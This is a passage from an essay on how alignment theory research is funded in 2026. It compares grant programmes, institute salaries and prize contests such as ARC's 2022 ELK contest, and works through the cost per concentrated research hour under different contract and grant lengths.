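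Grants also take time after the award. Chemistry World's *Survey finds principal investigators' time taken up by grant writing* reports on a 2012 survey of more than 13,000 American scientists with government grants. Administration took up 42 percent of the time they spent on these projects: 15.4 percent went to applications, 13.6 percent to running the grant after the award, 7.6 percent to reports and 5.7 percent to other work before the award. According to the National Academies, the total had risen to 44.3 percent by 2018, and the burden was heavier outside physics and mathematics. Theorists don't have to fill in forms about animals, patients or hazardous chemicals, so these averages probably overstate their burden.

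Funders can reduce the time researchers spend on grant applications. *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review* describes an Australian health research centre that asked for short proposals in 2012 and 2013. Applicants spent an average of about seven days on a proposal and heard the result in six to eight weeks. The grants were fairly small, typically 60,000 to 75,000 Australian dollars, but would have covered several months of a theorist's salary.

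### Who pays in 2026

Philanthropists, governments and AI companies all pay for alignment theory, on very different terms. The Alignment Project is the largest public programme with a substantial share of theory. Its first round gave more than £27 million to over 60 projects, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, averaging about £450,000, and researchers could also get computing resources and advice from the institute's alignment team. The institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* says that the grant money can cover salaries, and that the size and duration of each project are considered case by case.

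About 7.5 percent of applications succeeded. If each took 116 hours, applicants spent about 1,550 hours for every grant awarded, or a year and a half of one professor's research time. This could be an overestimate, because the 116-hour figure is for American federal grants, which may take longer to apply for.

The programme has also been hard to plan around. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* reported in February 2026 that a second round would follow later in the year. Griffin (2026) expected it to open in the summer, according to *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, published in March. The institute has since closed applications and says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. A theorist who had counted on the second round would have needed other funding at short notice.

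AI companies contribute to the Alignment Project too. Capacity reports that OpenAI gave about £5.6 million, which is around a fifth of the total. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also backers. A theorist whose results might embarrass these companies would be safer with some funding from other sources.

The UK AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund has stricter terms. The institute's *Grants* page lists grants of £50,000 to £200,000 per project, usually paid monthly in arrears once the researchers have reported on agreed milestones. The fund is mainly for work on AI security, where researchers can plan a series of tests. It would suit theory badly, because a theorist looking for a definition can't promise to find it by a set date. Payment in arrears is also difficult for anyone without savings or an employer.

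Researchers at salaried institutes don't each have to win a grant. Resolution's $160 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving would pay 80 people for five years if each cost $400,000 (an invented figure) a year in salary, computing and overheads. But researchers there depend on one institute and one main funder. MIRI's agent-foundations team lost the same kind of security when MIRI's leaders changed their minds.

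Smaller donors fill some of the gaps. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Ryan Kidd explains a $25,000 grant to a fellowship programme for speculative research. He thought the large AI safety funders had moved towards applied work, and admitted that he didn't know how to evaluate this kind of research. He relied on the people running the programme to choose well. This is a sensible way for a donor to save time, but those people still have to work out how to judge the research.

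In early 2022 ARC tried funding alignment theory through prizes. It invited proposals for solving the diamond problem (eliciting latent knowledge) and received 197. It gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

| Source of money | Amount | Length or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million for the institute | Part depends on hiring |
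| Alignment Project | £50,000 to £1 million per project | Case by case; now closed |
| Challenge Fund | £50,000 to £200,000 per project | Monthly, after milestone reports |
| Kidd's grant to PIBBSS | $25,000 for the programme | Fellowships last about three months |
| ARC's 2022 contest | $1,000 to $20,000 per winning proposal | Paid after judging |
| HHMI, for comparison | Salary and laboratory costs | Now seven years |

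None of the alignment funding in the table guarantees a theorist seven years of freedom. A permanent post at an institute may last that long, but only if the institute stays funded and interested in theory.

### The price of a concentrated hour

Suppose a funder pays a full-time theorist $150,000 a year, and the theorist does 20 concentrated hours of work a week for 46 weeks. The funder gets 920 concentrated hours at about $163 each. The funder could instead offer a professor $75,000 for a half-time contract. If the professor spends 15 concentrated hours a week on it over the same 46 weeks, the funder gets 690 hours at about $109 each.

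The half-time contract looks like a bargain because the funder pays for half of a working week but gets three-quarters of the concentrated hours. For someone who could take either job, moving from half-time to full-time would cost another $75,000 and add only 230 of these hours, or $326 per hour. For the $150,000 that one full-time professor costs, the funder could hire two half-time professors and get 30 concentrated hours a week instead of 20.

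As with any part-time post, the professor's other job may compete for the same concentration. Someone with about 20 good hours a week can give 15 to the contract only if their other work needs no more than five.

| Concentrated hours a week left for the contract | Cost per hour |
|---|---|
| 15 | $109 |
| 10 | $163 |
| 5 | $326 |

The saving disappears at ten hours a week, so a funder should find out what the professor does with the other half of the week before offering a half-time contract. Paying the university to release the professor from a lecture course may help them concentrate more than paying them extra to work evenings and weekends.

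Research time that is cheaper per hour can still be worse value. Switching between two jobs takes time, and two people who each know half of an argument may work more slowly than one person who knows all of it.

Short grants also raise the price. Suppose the full-time theorist has to write five proposals of 116 hours each to win one grant, and that this comes out of concentrated time:

| Length of each grant | Concentrated hours a year left for research | Cost per hour |
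|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 340 | $441 |
| 3 years | 727 | $206 |
| 7 years | 837 | $179 |

These figures are too high for most theorists, because they can do budgets and forms in the afternoon when they are tired, and writing a proposal can improve the research. But moving from one-year to three-year grants saves so much time that it would be worth doing even if the true loss were a quarter as large. Moving from three years to seven saves much less, so the argument for very long grants has to depend on how they affect which problems theorists choose.

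### Hours, results or years

Paying by the hour works when the funder can see what each hour produces, as in checking a formal statement, supervising a fellow or working through a list of cases. For open-ended theory, the funder would have to trust theorists' reports of their own concentration, which nobody else can observe. The Berlin violinists overestimated their practice time by more than a fifth even though they had no financial reason to. Hourly pay would also reward a theorist for working through a bad afternoon when a walk would do more good.

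Paying by result removes the need to count hours but puts the risk on the theorist. Suppose a theorist has a 10 percent chance each year of solving an important problem. To match an annual salary of $150,000 on average, the prize would have to be $1.5 million, and the theorist would still have a 59 percent chance of earning nothing in five years. Only people with savings or another job could afford to try, and they would reasonably want a larger prize for the risk.

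ARC's contest paid for promising ideas instead of requiring a full solution. It paid an average of about $1,400 per proposal, including the losing ones. If a typical proposal took 20 hours (an invented figure), entrants earned about $70 an hour, far less than a full-time theorist's concentrated hours cost. A contest like this can cheaply collect ideas and find people worth hiring, but it can't support anyone for the years that a new framework may take. A very large prize might even reduce its winners' later output on the same problem, if alignment theorists responded as Fields medallists did.

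Prizes also depend on good judging. Suppose that 100 theorists each work for a year and ten make real progress. If the judges recognise 80 percent of the successes but mistake 5 percent of the failures for successes, they would award eight prizes correctly and four or five by mistake, so about a third of the money would go to failed work. This share grows as real progress becomes rarer, even if the judges are just as accurate.

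A funder can offer a prize for proving a precisely stated conjecture, because Lean can check the proof. If ARC needs a proof of a particular statement in complexity theory, it can offer money for one without having to judge how promising any researcher is, and it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI system finds it. ARC only has to make sure that the formal statement is the right one. A prize for finding a definition would have no such check.

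A funder who pays a multi-year salary accepts that most years will bring no major result. One theorist with the 10 percent annual chance costs $750,000 over five years and will more likely than not solve nothing. Ten such theorists cost $7.5 million, and if their chances are independent, the chance that all ten fail is about 0.5 percent. So a funder can reduce the risk by supporting several approaches that don't share a weakness, but can't reduce it much by watching one person more closely.

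Some of the money will also go to people who have stopped trying. Ending every salary after two years without a result would mostly remove people who were unlucky, since a few failed years are only weak evidence that a problem is hopeless. It would also push theorists towards problems that are easy to explain to a funder. tsvibt advises people working on the hardest alignment problems to make up for the lack of support by doing some work on the side that others can understand more easily, and warns them to notice when they are hoping an idea is good because it might bring funding.

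More money won't help alignment theory if funders can't tell good theory from bad. A sudden increase in government funding could fill the field with respectable projects that have little to do with the main problem, and the researchers running them would then judge the next round of applications. On the other hand, France has many publicly funded permanent posts for mathematicians and is exceptionally strong in pure mathematics, although bad work is easier to spot in mathematics than in alignment theory.

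A reasonable compromise would be to pay a salary for five years, with a review in the third year by two theorists from outside the institute. The reviewers should ask which definitions the theorist has ruled out, which examples they have settled and why they changed direction, since someone who has honestly spent three years on a dead end can usually explain in detail why it failed. If the reviewers recommend stopping, the funder could pay for one more year while the theorist finds other work. That would cost $150,000 for each theorist the funder lets go, but the others could take risks without fearing that one failure would leave them with no income.
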